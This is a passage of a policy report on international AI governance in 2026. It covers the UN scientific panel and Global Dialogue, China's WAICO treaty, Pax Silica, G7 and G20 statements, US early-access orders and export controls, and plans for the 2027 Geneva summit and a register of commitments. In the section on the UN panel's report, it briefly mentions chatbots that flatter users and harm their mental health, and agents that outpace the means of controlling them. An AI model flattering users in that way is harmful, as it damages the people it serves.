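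Bômont and Marangio, who work for the EU's security research institute, advise the EU to build on African-led frameworks instead of setting up parallel ones. They also say openly what Europe wants in return, including a growing market, an ally when countries negotiate technical standards, and more independence from the United States and China.

Europe therefore has reasons both to support African institutions and to spread its own rules, and the evidence so far does not show that it has done only one. The similarity of the laws does not settle the dispute, because a government may borrow a European rule simply because it works. A change in Europe that resulted from African priorities would be more telling. As a start, Musoni and Mabika propose that regulators let African developers test their AI systems in a supervised setting and show that they meet European requirements. This would give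 African companies a way into the EU market, though the requirements would still be European.

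## Other forums and national measures in 2026

Governments discussed AI at several large meetings outside the summit series between June and September 2026. The United Nations opened a dialogue in Geneva for all its members, and China founded the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) in Shanghai. But the American government alone made the decision that took two of the most advanced models off the market that summer.

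| Meeting in 2026 | Date | Who took part | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 summit, Évian | 15–17 June | The G7, with five partner countries | Nine declarations, one of them on protecting minors online |
| Pax Silica summit, Washington | 25–26 June | The United States and its partners | A joint statement by 35 countries |
| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva | 6–7 July | Open to all 193 UN members | Proposals, and a second session in May 2027 |
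| WAICO signing, Shanghai | 16 July | 29 countries at first, 38 by November | A treaty founding an organisation |
| G20 innovation ministers | 2 September | The G20 | A consensus statement |

### The UN's scientific panel

In the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 political agreement, UN members promised to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The General Assembly created both without a vote in August 2025, but members were divided when it appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026. The United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments, and 117 countries voted in favour. No country has a veto in the Assembly, so the panel went ahead.

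The UN panel's members come from every region of the world and serve in a personal capacity, according to UN News interviews carried by AllAfrica (2026). Governments nominate the advisers to the International AI Safety Report, which is how the United States could leave that panel, but it has no adviser to withdraw from the UN panel.

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving roughly a tenth for all other countries. The size of the software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. The panel also documented links between chatbots that flatter their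 users and severe harm to mental health.

The panel found that lack of access to the technology is only part of the gap between rich and poor countries. Many countries also lack the infrastructure, skilled people and public institutions to influence how AI develops. If the panel is right, free models alone will not close the gap.

Tanner and colleagues also report on an expert discussion of the summer's meetings, held on 23 July under a rule that keeps speakers anonymous. Participants thought that the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report were converging on the same risks, including lost jobs and biological weapons. Both include the warning that by the time a danger is proven, it may be too late to act. But Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

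Bengio and his co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence. The panel plans a short brief on how well different governance instruments work, which could help show whether voluntary promises like those made at the summits change anything.

### The first Global Dialogue

The UN Global Dialogue first met on 6 and 7 July 2026 at Palexpo in Geneva. It was open to more than twice as many countries as endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and companies, researchers and campaign groups also attended. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, chaired it. One of its four themes was "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", although the New Delhi Declaration had left out the word "safe".

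The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions during six months of consultations beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with things such as skills, data and computing power) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This helps to explain why the summits' declarations moved away from severe risks as more governments joined, though not why the New Delhi text left out safety altogether.

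At the opening session, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries and controls on autonomous weapons, and urged that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. Only the data-centre proposal has a deadline, and a secretary-general cannot bind anyone to it. He also promoted the global AI fund that he had called for in New Delhi. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that more than 20 governments had nominated centres for a UN-supported capacity-building network.

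Tanner and colleagues record no new government commitments at the Dialogue. Some participants in the July discussion saw it as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to influence global rules. Others found it abstract and could not see what would follow. The General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027, whereas the scientific panel has a three-year term. The UN is also getting a new secretary-general, who will have to decide how much effort to put into the Dialogue.

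### What governments said in Geneva

The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser at the White House science office, to Geneva. She spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. The United States had sent a more senior official, Michael Kratsios, to New Delhi in February, where he rejected global governance of AI outright. Sending an adviser to Geneva was consistent with that view.

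Roberto Viola, speaking for the EU and its member states, stressed the need for credible and independent science and warned against a race to the bottom. The EU had an interest in preventing one, because other countries could attract companies by offering weaker rules than those in its AI Act.

China made its most visible effort at a neighbouring event, the AI for Good summit, which the ITU ran at Palexpo from 7 to 10 July. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) describes a very large Chinese delegation that promoted free Chinese models as the future for most of the world. At one meeting, dozens of Chinese officials and executives told ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and elsewhere how open-source AI could help their economies. The heads of the leading American AI companies did not attend, although Microsoft, Google and Meta were well represented.

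Tammsaar told UN News that developing countries were worried the gap would grow too fast for them ever to catch up. African officials in Geneva were still cautious about the Chinese offer. Nkundwe Mwasaga runs the ICT Commission in Tanzania, where Chinese firms built the national fibre network with Chinese state loans. He told Capelouto that "America leads the pack" and that China was catching up. He is developing a national model that local start-ups can build on with either American or Chinese AI. The director of Cameroon's IT agency said his country was testing a small model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe.

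On 2 July President Paul Kagame of Rwanda launched the AI for Good Global Commission with the heads of Salesforce and the ITU. It first met on 8 July, during the AI for Good summit. Its roughly 44 members include leaders from Namibia, Nigeria and Togo and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic, but it has no power over its members' companies. Its stated priority is the 2.2 billion people who are offline. That is closer to the African Union's agenda than anything agreed at Bletchley.

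### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai less than a year later. Unlike the summit series, WAICO has a treaty, a headquarters and formal members. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Guterres attended the ceremony.

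Eight more countries signed at the end of July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists them as Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November there were 38 founding members, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), a report for China's state news agency.

After the signing, China's legislature approved the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization on 6 November, according to 北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), making China the first country to ratify it. Казаков's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reported that the Russian government accepted it twelve days later. In November, China's foreign ministry was still speaking of bringing the organisation into operation.

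### What WAICO's members have to do

Members appear to have taken on very few duties. 海口网's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), which carries a report by the Chinese state broadcaster, says the agreement covers the organisation's aims, principles, functions, structure, membership and decision-making. These are mostly rules for running the organisation. The official accounts mention no duty to test a model, limit its release or pay a fixed contribution.

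Chinese officials presented it as an advantage that WAICO membership would not affect a country's cooperation with anyone else or place "unnecessary" constraints on how it develops AI. WAICO is the reverse of the Seoul Commitments, because its members have signed a treaty that seems to require little of them.

WAICO plans mainly to train people, share technology and match countries that need AI services with those that can supply them. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body whose members include Russia and Kazakhstan, also lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's main functions.

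The work on standards could matter more than the training. A country that adopts a technical standard tends to buy equipment that meets it, often from the companies that helped write it. Capelouto points out that Chinese firms have already helped shape UN standards on facial recognition, which many developing countries adopted. A US State Department spokesperson told him that Chinese partnerships start with promises and end in dependence on Chinese infrastructure and "substandard Chinese technical standards". American companies clearly stand to gain from that argument, but dependence is still a reasonable worry for a new member.

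President Xi Jinping made the clearest promise. In Shanghai he offered 5,000 AI training places over five years to people from developing countries, as well as cooperation centres with the African Union and with ASEAN, the group of Southeast Asian states. Outsiders could count the places if China publishes the figures. The training offer is modest, at about 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world.

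### More than a dozen African members

Ten of the first 29 signatories were African, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). They include Cameroon, as its telecoms regulator ART announced, and Lesotho, according to the Lesotho Tribune. Ethiopia was also among them, and its innovation minister signed in person, according to Addis Fortune's *Ethiopia Joins Global AI Cooperation Body as Founding Member*. Sudan, Tanzania and Togo bring the African total to at least 13 of the 38 members.

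African countries make up about a third of WAICO, compared with 13% of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Cameroon, Lesotho, Sudan and Togo had never endorsed a summit text. Participants in the July discussion said that WAICO had few African members, which does not fit these numbers. They may have meant that few African presidents or senior ministers had signed.

A government can join the treaty without choosing Chinese technology. Cameroon signed while testing its model for civil servants on an American mainframe, and Tanzania signed three days after Mwasaga's comments appeared. They seem to give up little by joining and may gain training places or cheaper computing power, which makes the treaty more useful to them than a summit declaration that offered neither.

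No major Western democracy has joined WAICO. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes the members as mostly from Asia, Africa and Latin America, with some from Europe. The European members include Russia, Belarus and Serbia. Brazil and Indonesia are also members, which gives the organisation some influence beyond China's closest partners.

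### A rival to the UN or an addition to it

Graylin and colleagues set out two interpretations of WAICO. The first is that China wants to set standards and make other countries dependent on it before the UN can agree anything binding, and that the absence of Western democracies is deliberate. The second is that WAICO's programme closely resembles the UN's proposed fund, so the two could work together. Graylin thinks the first is right about China's intentions and the second is right about WAICO's actual work. He recommends that Western governments take part as observers or in technical projects, because a boycott would leave to China the subject that most governments rank first.

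Participants in the July discussion were more dismissive and described WAICO as closer to a public relations exercise than a source of clear commitments. They thought China had done more for other countries' capabilities by releasing open models than through diplomacy. Both assessments date from the organisation's first weeks. Its first programme of work will be better evidence than the signing ceremony, and others can check one part of it, the offer of 5,000 training places.

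The United States has its own grouping, Pax Silica, the supply-chain alliance that India has joined. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined around the time of its Washington summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. At the summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement in favour of AI that promotes growth.

The State Department expects to make three awards under Pax Silica, of $1 million to $50 million each, for a system to track and speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a pilot at Panama's ports. But participants in the July discussion complained that Pax Silica had no public plan and too little funding for its ambitions.

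Several of them also feared that Pax Silica and WAICO would split the discussion between an American and a Chinese camp. Kazakhstan has joined both, so the division is not complete.

### The G7 and the G20

France hosted the G7 leaders at Évian from 15 to 17 June. For the first time, the host invited the heads of AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral, to a working lunch with the leaders. Two African countries, Kenya and Egypt, took part as partner countries, along with India, South Korea and Brazil.

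The leaders agreed most on protecting children. They called for companies to design their products with safety in mind from the start and to adapt AI systems to the user's age. They also promised coordinated action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and wanted national rules on the subject to become more compatible. In New Delhi, child safety had been discussed on the sidelines but left out of the declaration. The seven rich democracies evidently found it easier to agree on the issue than the 90 very different governments there had.

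The leaders did less on frontier AI. They discussed supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. In May their digital ministers had updated the Hiroshima reporting framework, under which companies voluntarily describe how they manage risks, but the leaders' texts did not mention it. The framework is the closest the G7 has to a way of checking on AI companies, and support from the leaders might have persuaded more companies to use it.

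The G20's innovation ministers issued a consensus statement on 2 September. The G20 is one of the few groups in which the United States, China, Russia, the European Union and the African Union all negotiate as members. Because the statement required consensus, any of them could block a sentence. The G7 has fewer interests to reconcile and can be more specific, but its texts do not commit China, where most of the leading open models come from.

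### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

In May 2026 the American and Chinese leaders agreed to open a dialogue on AI between their governments. This could matter more for frontier AI than any of the larger forums, because nearly all the leading developers are in those two countries. It is unclear what the dialogue had produced by December.

Participants in the July discussion thought the two governments could start with narrow subjects, such as how to respond to misuse of an open model or how to report risks to the financial system. Graylin, who spoke to Chinese researchers, companies and officials' contacts in Shanghai, came to a similar view. He found that Chinese regulators mostly use "safety" to mean control of information. He thought a proposal about AI escaping human control would probably fail, but one about stopping criminals from using AI for cyberattacks or chemical and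 biological weapons would have a better chance.

He also heard a proposal for the two countries to cooperate without common laws. They would agree on how to classify and report AI incidents and which are most urgent, and would recognise some of each other's tests. The model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies accepted rules for avoiding collisions while remaining adversaries. Several people in Shanghai also supported an international standard for safety evaluations, similar to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

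Trust is the main obstacle. Graylin's Chinese contacts were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep an agreement. They most wanted Washington to remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists. A sceptic would object that removing them gives China something valuable in return for goodwill. Graylin accepts that China's motives are self-interested but thinks a small, reversible trial would still be an improvement, provided each side could check what the other did.

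More seriously, he found that the United States had neither the officials to carry out such a technical arrangement nor the political support at home to sustain it. He reached that conclusion two months after the leaders' agreement, which suggests that the dialogue had not yet created a working channel.

### American controls on new models

President Trump signed an order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026. Under the order, officials use a classified process to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its release. The order describes this access as voluntary and explicitly rules out any licensing requirement.

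It does not specify what officials should do with the 30 days beyond identifying whether a model is covered. The Treasury and two security agencies are in charge. The standards institute that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly America's AI safety institute, only has to be consulted. The center already had agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the new system would use those tests or run separately from them.

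Ten days later the government showed that it did not need companies' consent. Export controls allow a government to forbid the supply of a technology to foreigners without its permission. On 12 June the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, and the models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The ban was in force when the G7 leaders had lunch with AI executives at Évian, and it was unrelated to any of the leaders' declarations.

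After that, early access is hard to regard as entirely voluntary, because a company that refuses has to consider that the same government can stop its exports. Lawfare's article calls the result a licensing system in practice, despite what the order says. The arrangement also lacks the published rules of a normal licensing system. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

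The controls stopped a company from offering a finished model, which no summit text has done. Capelouto reports massive disruption for foreign companies and governments that used the two models, none of which had a say in the decision. Many Pax Silica members have since asked for assurances that they will keep access to American models. Some companies are turning to Chinese models or using a mixture of Chinese and American ones, so a measure meant to protect American security may have helped China find customers.

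### China's proposed controls on exports

Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that Chinese officials were also considering tighter export controls on advanced models. Yet the heads of Chinese AI companies told Graylin the same month that they were under no pressure to stop releasing open models. He suggested that the companies had not been told, that officials disagreed among themselves, or that the planned restrictions were narrower than the reports implied.

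The draft that followed on 16 October fits the last of these explanations best. It covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model in a data centre in Kenya, for example, but not to let Kenyans use it through a website or app. Technology already public through open-source releases or research papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get a simpler licence.

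China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list is ready, companies must register in advance any exports of the technologies on the draft list, as ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The proposal is awkward for Xi, who told the Shanghai conference in July that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. It also matters to WAICO's members because, if they build public services on Chinese models, the Chinese government will be able to decide which later versions they can install, much as the American government decided in June who could use Anthropic's models.

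### Whether more forums help

Governments can act in smaller groups without waiting for all 193 UN member states to agree. China took less than a year to turn WAICO from a proposal into a treaty, and the G7 agreed on child safety without needing to persuade Russia. On this view, small groups can try out ideas that larger ones adopt later. One participant in the July discussion compared the UN to an orchestra conductor, which would coordinate the existing forums instead of producing more rules of its own.

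The opposite worry is that governments will favour whichever forum requires the least of them. The United States sent an adviser to the UN Dialogue but hosted the Pax Silica summit itself, and China is building an organisation that promises its members no unnecessary constraints. The choice of forum has made little difference so far because none of them requires much of its participants. It would matter a great deal if one proposed compulsory testing of frontier models, for example, because the countries with the most advanced developers could then put their effort into another forum.

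A more immediate problem for small delegations is that the meetings were so close together. From 6 to 10 July, the UN Global Dialogue, the AI for Good summit and a long-running UN forum on the information society overlapped in Geneva, and the Shanghai conference opened a week later. A large foreign ministry can send separate teams, but a small one may have to send the same few people to all four. Lillian Nalwoga had already listed the cost of international meetings among Africa's difficulties.

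Togo sent a minister to New Delhi but did not endorse the declaration. It is represented on the Africa AI Council and the AI for Good commission, and its digital minister, Cina Lawson, signed the WAICO agreement on 31 July. Togo evidently finds some of these forums worth its time, and taking part in several gives it more than one source of training and money. But its participation does not show that the forums achieve much together, since each takes staff time and none follows up on promises made in another.

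The different-speeds argument is therefore stronger for practical projects, such as training or tracking shipments, than for limits on frontier AI. A training course in Shanghai is useful even if the US government ignores it, but a safety limit that applies in only one of the two leading countries does not bind developers in the other. No forum in 2026 got both governments to accept such a limit.

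## Geneva 2027 and proposals to make commitments last

Switzerland will hold the fifth AI summit at Palexpo, Geneva's exhibition centre, on 21 and 22 June 2027. It has published a theme and a budget but not a draft declaration. Researchers and campaigners are using the time before the summit to argue for changes in how commitments are made and followed up.

### What Switzerland has decided

The Federal Council (2026), Switzerland's government, set out its plans for the Geneva summit on 12 August 2026. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The second priority again includes the word "safe", which is missing from the New Delhi Declaration. The government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who ran the research centre CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate.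 She will coordinate the preparations, bring in senior participants and suggest possible results. The government wants initiatives with a "lasting impact beyond the summit" but has not yet named any.

The UAE will co-chair the Geneva summit before hosting its own in 2028, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* (2026). Before Geneva, a series of events called "Road to Geneva" will let companies, researchers and campaign groups give their views, as Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications explains.

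Swiss leaders have described the summit's purpose in different ways. In February 2026 President Guy Parmelin said it would concentrate on international law and commonly accepted global rules, and urged smaller countries to "organise" so that a few powers did not control AI governance (BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*). In July Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, said international governance was good if it was "minimal" (Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister*, 2026). In September he said the most important goal was to show that Switzerland was the best place to invest in AI projects (Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel*, 2026). The same article mentions an AI code from Switzerland, which may become one of the summit's texts.

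A host can pursue all of these aims at once, but one that hopes to attract AI companies has a reason not to press them for promises they would find awkward.

The government's announcements give no special role to the European Union or the African Union. Both will have to prepare early if they want to influence the text. Even if the EU approves its endorsement as quickly as it did for New Delhi, the Commission would have to start by about mid-May 2027. The AU's heads of state usually meet in February, probably before there is a Swiss draft to discuss. Rösti has said that Switzerland will stress the participation of developing countries (La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026)), which the AU Commission could cite in asking for a place in the negotiations.

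### Ministers instead of presidents

Switzerland mainly wants ministers responsible for AI to attend, but it will also invite the leaders of previous host countries, according to La Télé's *Rösti veut que le sommet sur l’IA cadre le débat en Suisse* (2026). Rösti has presented this as a way to have "concrete" discussions. In August the government explained the choice by saying it had to save money.

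Internal papers from the Swiss communications and foreign affairs departments, released as UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), support the second explanation. Officials recommended a ministerial meeting because security for heads of state would add several million francs. They expected to spend about 5 million francs, compared with roughly 43 million for Britain's summit and €13 million, excluding security, for France's. The Swiss estimate has since risen to about 6 million francs.

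The officials admitted that a meeting of leaders would get more attention. The January 2025 memo *The Future of the AI Summit Series* also credits the involvement of heads of state with making companies take AI safety more seriously. But UVEK and EDA class Seoul as a ministerial summit, and companies made the most demanding promises of the series there. Geneva can get specific commitments without presidents, but only if the ministers who attend have permission to make them.

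The Swiss summit depended on outside money from the start. In June 2025 the two departments were about 2 million francs short and warned that Switzerland could not host the summit unless they closed the gap. By around the turn of the year, cantons, companies, foundations, universities and civil society groups had pledged 2.5 million francs, about two fifths of the current cost estimate.

The Federal Council has therefore made a rule that sponsors' contributions "will not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes". The rule is sensible, but the announcement does not explain who will check that it is followed. IBM, which joined the Seoul Commitments, was among the companies that had expressed interest in supporting the summit. Publishing each sponsor's name and contribution would let outsiders judge whether the rule was working.

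### Pressure from the Swiss parliament

Some Swiss politicians want much more than a minimal approach. *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Schurter, 2026) reports that members of every parliamentary group have called for the summit to centre on global AI risks.

In the boldest proposal, Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 colleagues asked the government to use the Geneva summit to start an international process towards a binding agreement on severe risks from especially capable AI systems. The government shared part of their concern but opposed the motion, as Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported on 13 November.

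The Swiss government responded more favourably to a cross-party motion asking for more ambition and the funding to support it. The Green politician Gerhard Andrey (2026) writes in *Parldigi direkt* that the government hesitated at first but now recommends that parliament accept the motion. Andrey wants an international basis for handling extreme risks, as already exists for nuclear energy and large banks. He also wants independent testing and suggests that Switzerland's national test institute for cybersecurity could become a laboratory whose findings other countries trust.

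Together, the two responses suggest that the government will accept a more ambitious summit as long as it does not have to begin negotiating a treaty. Non-binding promises with better follow-up would meet that condition.

### The Oxford plan for a more permanent series

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's January 2025 memo is the most detailed plan for changing the summit series. Its contributors came from universities and research groups in several countries, including China, and from Google DeepMind. They wanted the summits to stay focused on the most capable AI systems, though they did not all agree with every recommendation.

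Their main idea was to divide each summit into two tracks. In Track 1, a core group of governments would agree the agenda and negotiate on advanced AI, with the leading companies taking part, perhaps as observers. The host would set the agenda for Track 2, which would be open to many more countries and cover uses of AI in the public interest.

The memo describes three kinds of secretariat. Under light coordination, the host does most of the work with help from past and future hosts, as in the G20. This is cheap and flexible, but records and knowledge get lost. A fully independent secretariat would provide continuity but would cost more and leave each host less freedom. The memo recommends a compromise between the two, in which a small team stays from one summit to the next and works with staff chosen by the host.

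The July 2026 follow-up to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* again called for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings, so that wider public involvement would not displace work on frontier AI. The table compares the memo's six recommendations with the situation in December 2026.

| Subject | Recommendation in January 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
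| Frequency | A summit every year, with technical and ministerial meetings in between | Sixteen months between New Delhi and Geneva, the longest gap so far |
| Secretariat | A small core team kept for several summits | Still improvised by each host |
| Participants | Two tracks | One summit with two priorities |
| Choosing hosts | Regions take turns and core countries bid, with a decision two years ahead | Hosts known until 2028, but still without a formal procedure |
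| Agenda | Three successive hosts coordinate a plan for several years | Still set mainly by the host, though the UAE will co-chair Geneva |
| Other bodies | Regular contact with the UN and the network of safety institutes | Swiss officials want to avoid duplicating the UN Global Dialogue |

The series has made the most progress on choosing hosts, probably because early notice helps everyone without limiting what any government can do. UVEK and EDA describe an informal "troika" of the previous, current and next hosts, which is close to what the memo proposed. Governments have mostly not adopted the recommendations that would require them to share control or pay for staff.

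Under the memo's proposal, only countries in the core group, Track 1, could bid to host a summit. The provisional list for Track 1 consists of the EU and 15 countries. Switzerland is not on it, so it could not have hosted the Geneva summit unless the core group had admitted it. Yet few countries better fit the memo's own recommendation to choose neutral venues so that all the major AI powers will come.

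### A public register of promises

Many people preparing for Geneva care more about what happens after the summit than about who attends. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) reports that people consulted in April 2026 were clearly frustrated with summits that produce principles without carrying them out.

On 6 May more than 65 people from governments, companies, research institutes and campaign groups discussed the problem at an online workshop that Swiss officials co-hosted. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) summarises what they wanted:

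- a public register of commitments, each with a named owner and a timetable
- reviews between summits
- some form of independent monitoring

A register would make it much easier to find out who promised what and by when. At present, finding out means searching declarations, company announcements, chair's statements and the websites of four host governments. Even specialists make mistakes. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum*, for instance, says the New Delhi Declaration emphasizes transparency and data about how people use AI. The declaration contains neither, and the promise to publish usage data came from companies in a separate document.

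Participants discussed several models, including the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which governments examine each other's human rights records, with a traffic-light system to show progress on recommendations. Another was the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, under which countries publish what they earn from oil, gas and mining. The North American group liked the Global Network Initiative's own approach, with named members and annual reviews, but thought a simple tracker might be easier to achieve. The Asian group suggested that organisers require every proposal for a summit session to name an owner and a review process. This would take almost no resources, and Switzerland could do it without asking other governments.

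The African group was more concerned with what the promises should contain. Its members wanted protection against companies taking data from communities without consent, practical access to computing power for poorer countries, and links between African and Swiss universities. Participants from several regions asked for travel funding and help with visas, since a review process is of little use to people who cannot attend the meetings.

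The Midas Project graded companies on the Seoul Commitments, which showed that outsiders can monitor promises without a secretariat. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society, promised after the New Delhi summit to track past and future summit commitments. This tracking is useful, but AI companies helped to found the organisation and are members of it. Its findings would be more convincing if a group without such ties could check them.

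### What happened at the Nuclear Security Summits

The best precedent is a series of four summits, held between 2010 and 2016, on keeping nuclear material away from terrorists. They also produced non-binding declarations by consensus. But leaders brought national promises too, which diplomats nicknamed "house gifts", and governments reported on their progress at later summits.

Ukraine, for example, promised in April 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a bomb, by the next summit. The last of it left the country in March 2012, days before leaders met in Seoul. One government was responsible for the promise, which had a deadline and a measure that was hard to dispute, and the United States helped with the cost.

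In 2012 two American groups, the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, examined 67 promises that about 30 countries had made two years earlier. They found that governments had completed roughly 80% of them, a high rate for promises that no court could enforce. The summits may not have caused all of this progress, because governments could choose their own promises and some probably picked things they already planned to do.

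Governments could also go further in smaller groups, through joint offers known as "gift baskets". In 2014, 35 of the 53 participating countries promised to apply international nuclear security recommendations and to accept periodic reviews. Russia, China, India and Pakistan, which were among the countries that mattered most, did not join them at the time. Russia then stayed away from the final summit in 2016. Leaders passed work on to the UN, the International Atomic Energy Agency and three other bodies, but governments no longer had a next summit to prepare progress reports for.

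AI is harder to inspect and control than uranium, which inspectors can weigh and which a state usually owns or controls. Private companies own most frontier models and can copy them, and there is no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is. National promises may therefore work best for things governments control themselves, such as funding a testing institute, opening a dataset or sharing test results with another country.

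### How researchers score the G7 and the G20

The G7 and the G20 also make commitments that nobody can enforce. Researchers at the University of Toronto have tracked these commitments for many years. They select some from each summit, collect evidence of what each member has done, and give the member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or −1 for none. They then average the scores and convert them into percentages.

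The long-run averages are about three quarters for the G7 and about 70% for the G20. These figures overstate how often members fully keep their promises, because partial compliance counts as 50%. For example, if ten members of a group of 20 fully keep a promise, eight partly keep it and two do nothing, the average is (10 − 2) ÷ 20 = 0.4, which converts to (0.4 + 1) ÷ 2 = 70%.

The result also depends on which commitments are selected, and a government may act for reasons unrelated to the summit. Still, the method lets readers compare members and subjects over time. It could not be applied to most of the New Delhi Declaration, because taking note of something cannot be scored as +1 or −1.

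### One sentence rewritten as a pledge

The New Delhi Declaration's passage on the Trusted AI Commons, a planned collection of tools for testing AI systems, shows how much would have to change. The endorsers merely "recognize the development of" the Commons. A version that outsiders could check might look like this:

> *The following commitment is an illustration that no government has proposed.* By 31 December 2027, India's IT ministry will open the Trusted AI Commons with at least 40 free testing tools, including ten that work in African or Asian languages. The ministry will report the number of tools and users to the 2028 summit, and an independent organisation will check the figures.

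Each addition would probably meet resistance, judging by what governments have said and done at earlier summits.

| Addition | Who might object | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| India's IT ministry as owner | India, which would bear the cost and the blame; governments that want a say in a shared project | Name a second country to share the work |
| A deadline | Indian officials, who depend on outside developers to submit tools | Allow a delay if the ministry explains it publicly |
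| At least 40 tools | Testing institutes, because a number rewards quantity over quality | Count only tools that pass a published review |
| Ten tools in African or Asian languages | African governments, since all ten could be in Asian languages | Set a separate minimum for each continent |
| An independent check | The United States, which rejects global governance of AI; China and Russia, if the checker were the OECD, to which neither belongs | Limit the check to counting, and let India choose from several research groups |

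The check would be the hardest part to agree on, although it would require the least of most endorsers. Only India would have to open anything to inspection. The other governments would only have to accept that someone outside a summit may check a promise made there, but some of them would regard that as a precedent.

Negotiations could also produce a promise that is clear but too modest to be worth much, such as India agreeing to open the Commons with two tools by 2030. A register therefore needs to let outsiders comment on whether a promise is ambitious, as well as on whether its owner has kept it.

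### Getting governments to agree

A formal secretariat would need the consent of the governments that prefer loose texts, and the United States is unlikely to give it. The Oxford memo recognises this problem and argues that political will matters more than any particular design. But Switzerland and the UAE could start small without anyone else's permission, by sharing staff for the 2027 and 2028 summits and publishing a list of promises.

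Swiss officials told the May workshop that they wanted more continuity and were considering how to give the summit series a more permanent structure. Switzerland has its own reasons for this, since UVEK and EDA worried that UN headquarters might draw digital policy from Geneva to New York and that Gulf states were trying to attract international organisations. A secretariat in Geneva would help the city, although the UAE might want it in Abu Dhabi.

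A core group on frontier AI raises a problem of fairness, because the memo's provisional list does not include the African Union or any African or Latin American country. The memo also proposes rotating hosting between regions, but no African country would be eligible to bid. African governments could still join Track 2, but negotiations in Track 1 would produce the main political text.

Supporters of the core group can reply that a limit on dangerous models depends mainly on the few governments with leading developers, and that a meeting of 90 countries has not agreed on one. They also expect to review the membership criteria periodically. Their case for a small group is good, but it is weaker as a reason to leave out a whole continent. The AU already sits beside the EU in the G20, and one more seat would hardly make a group of 16 unmanageable. Kenya, which helped design tests for the network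 of safety institutes, would be another reasonable choice.

More precise promises might also attract fewer endorsers. In New Delhi, for example, far fewer governments endorsed the voluntary Charter on access to AI than the declaration. Governments could keep a general declaration for everyone and attach individual promises to it, as they did at the Nuclear Security Summits. Kenya could then promise to train testers and Britain to share a test method, without either having to agree to the other's promise.

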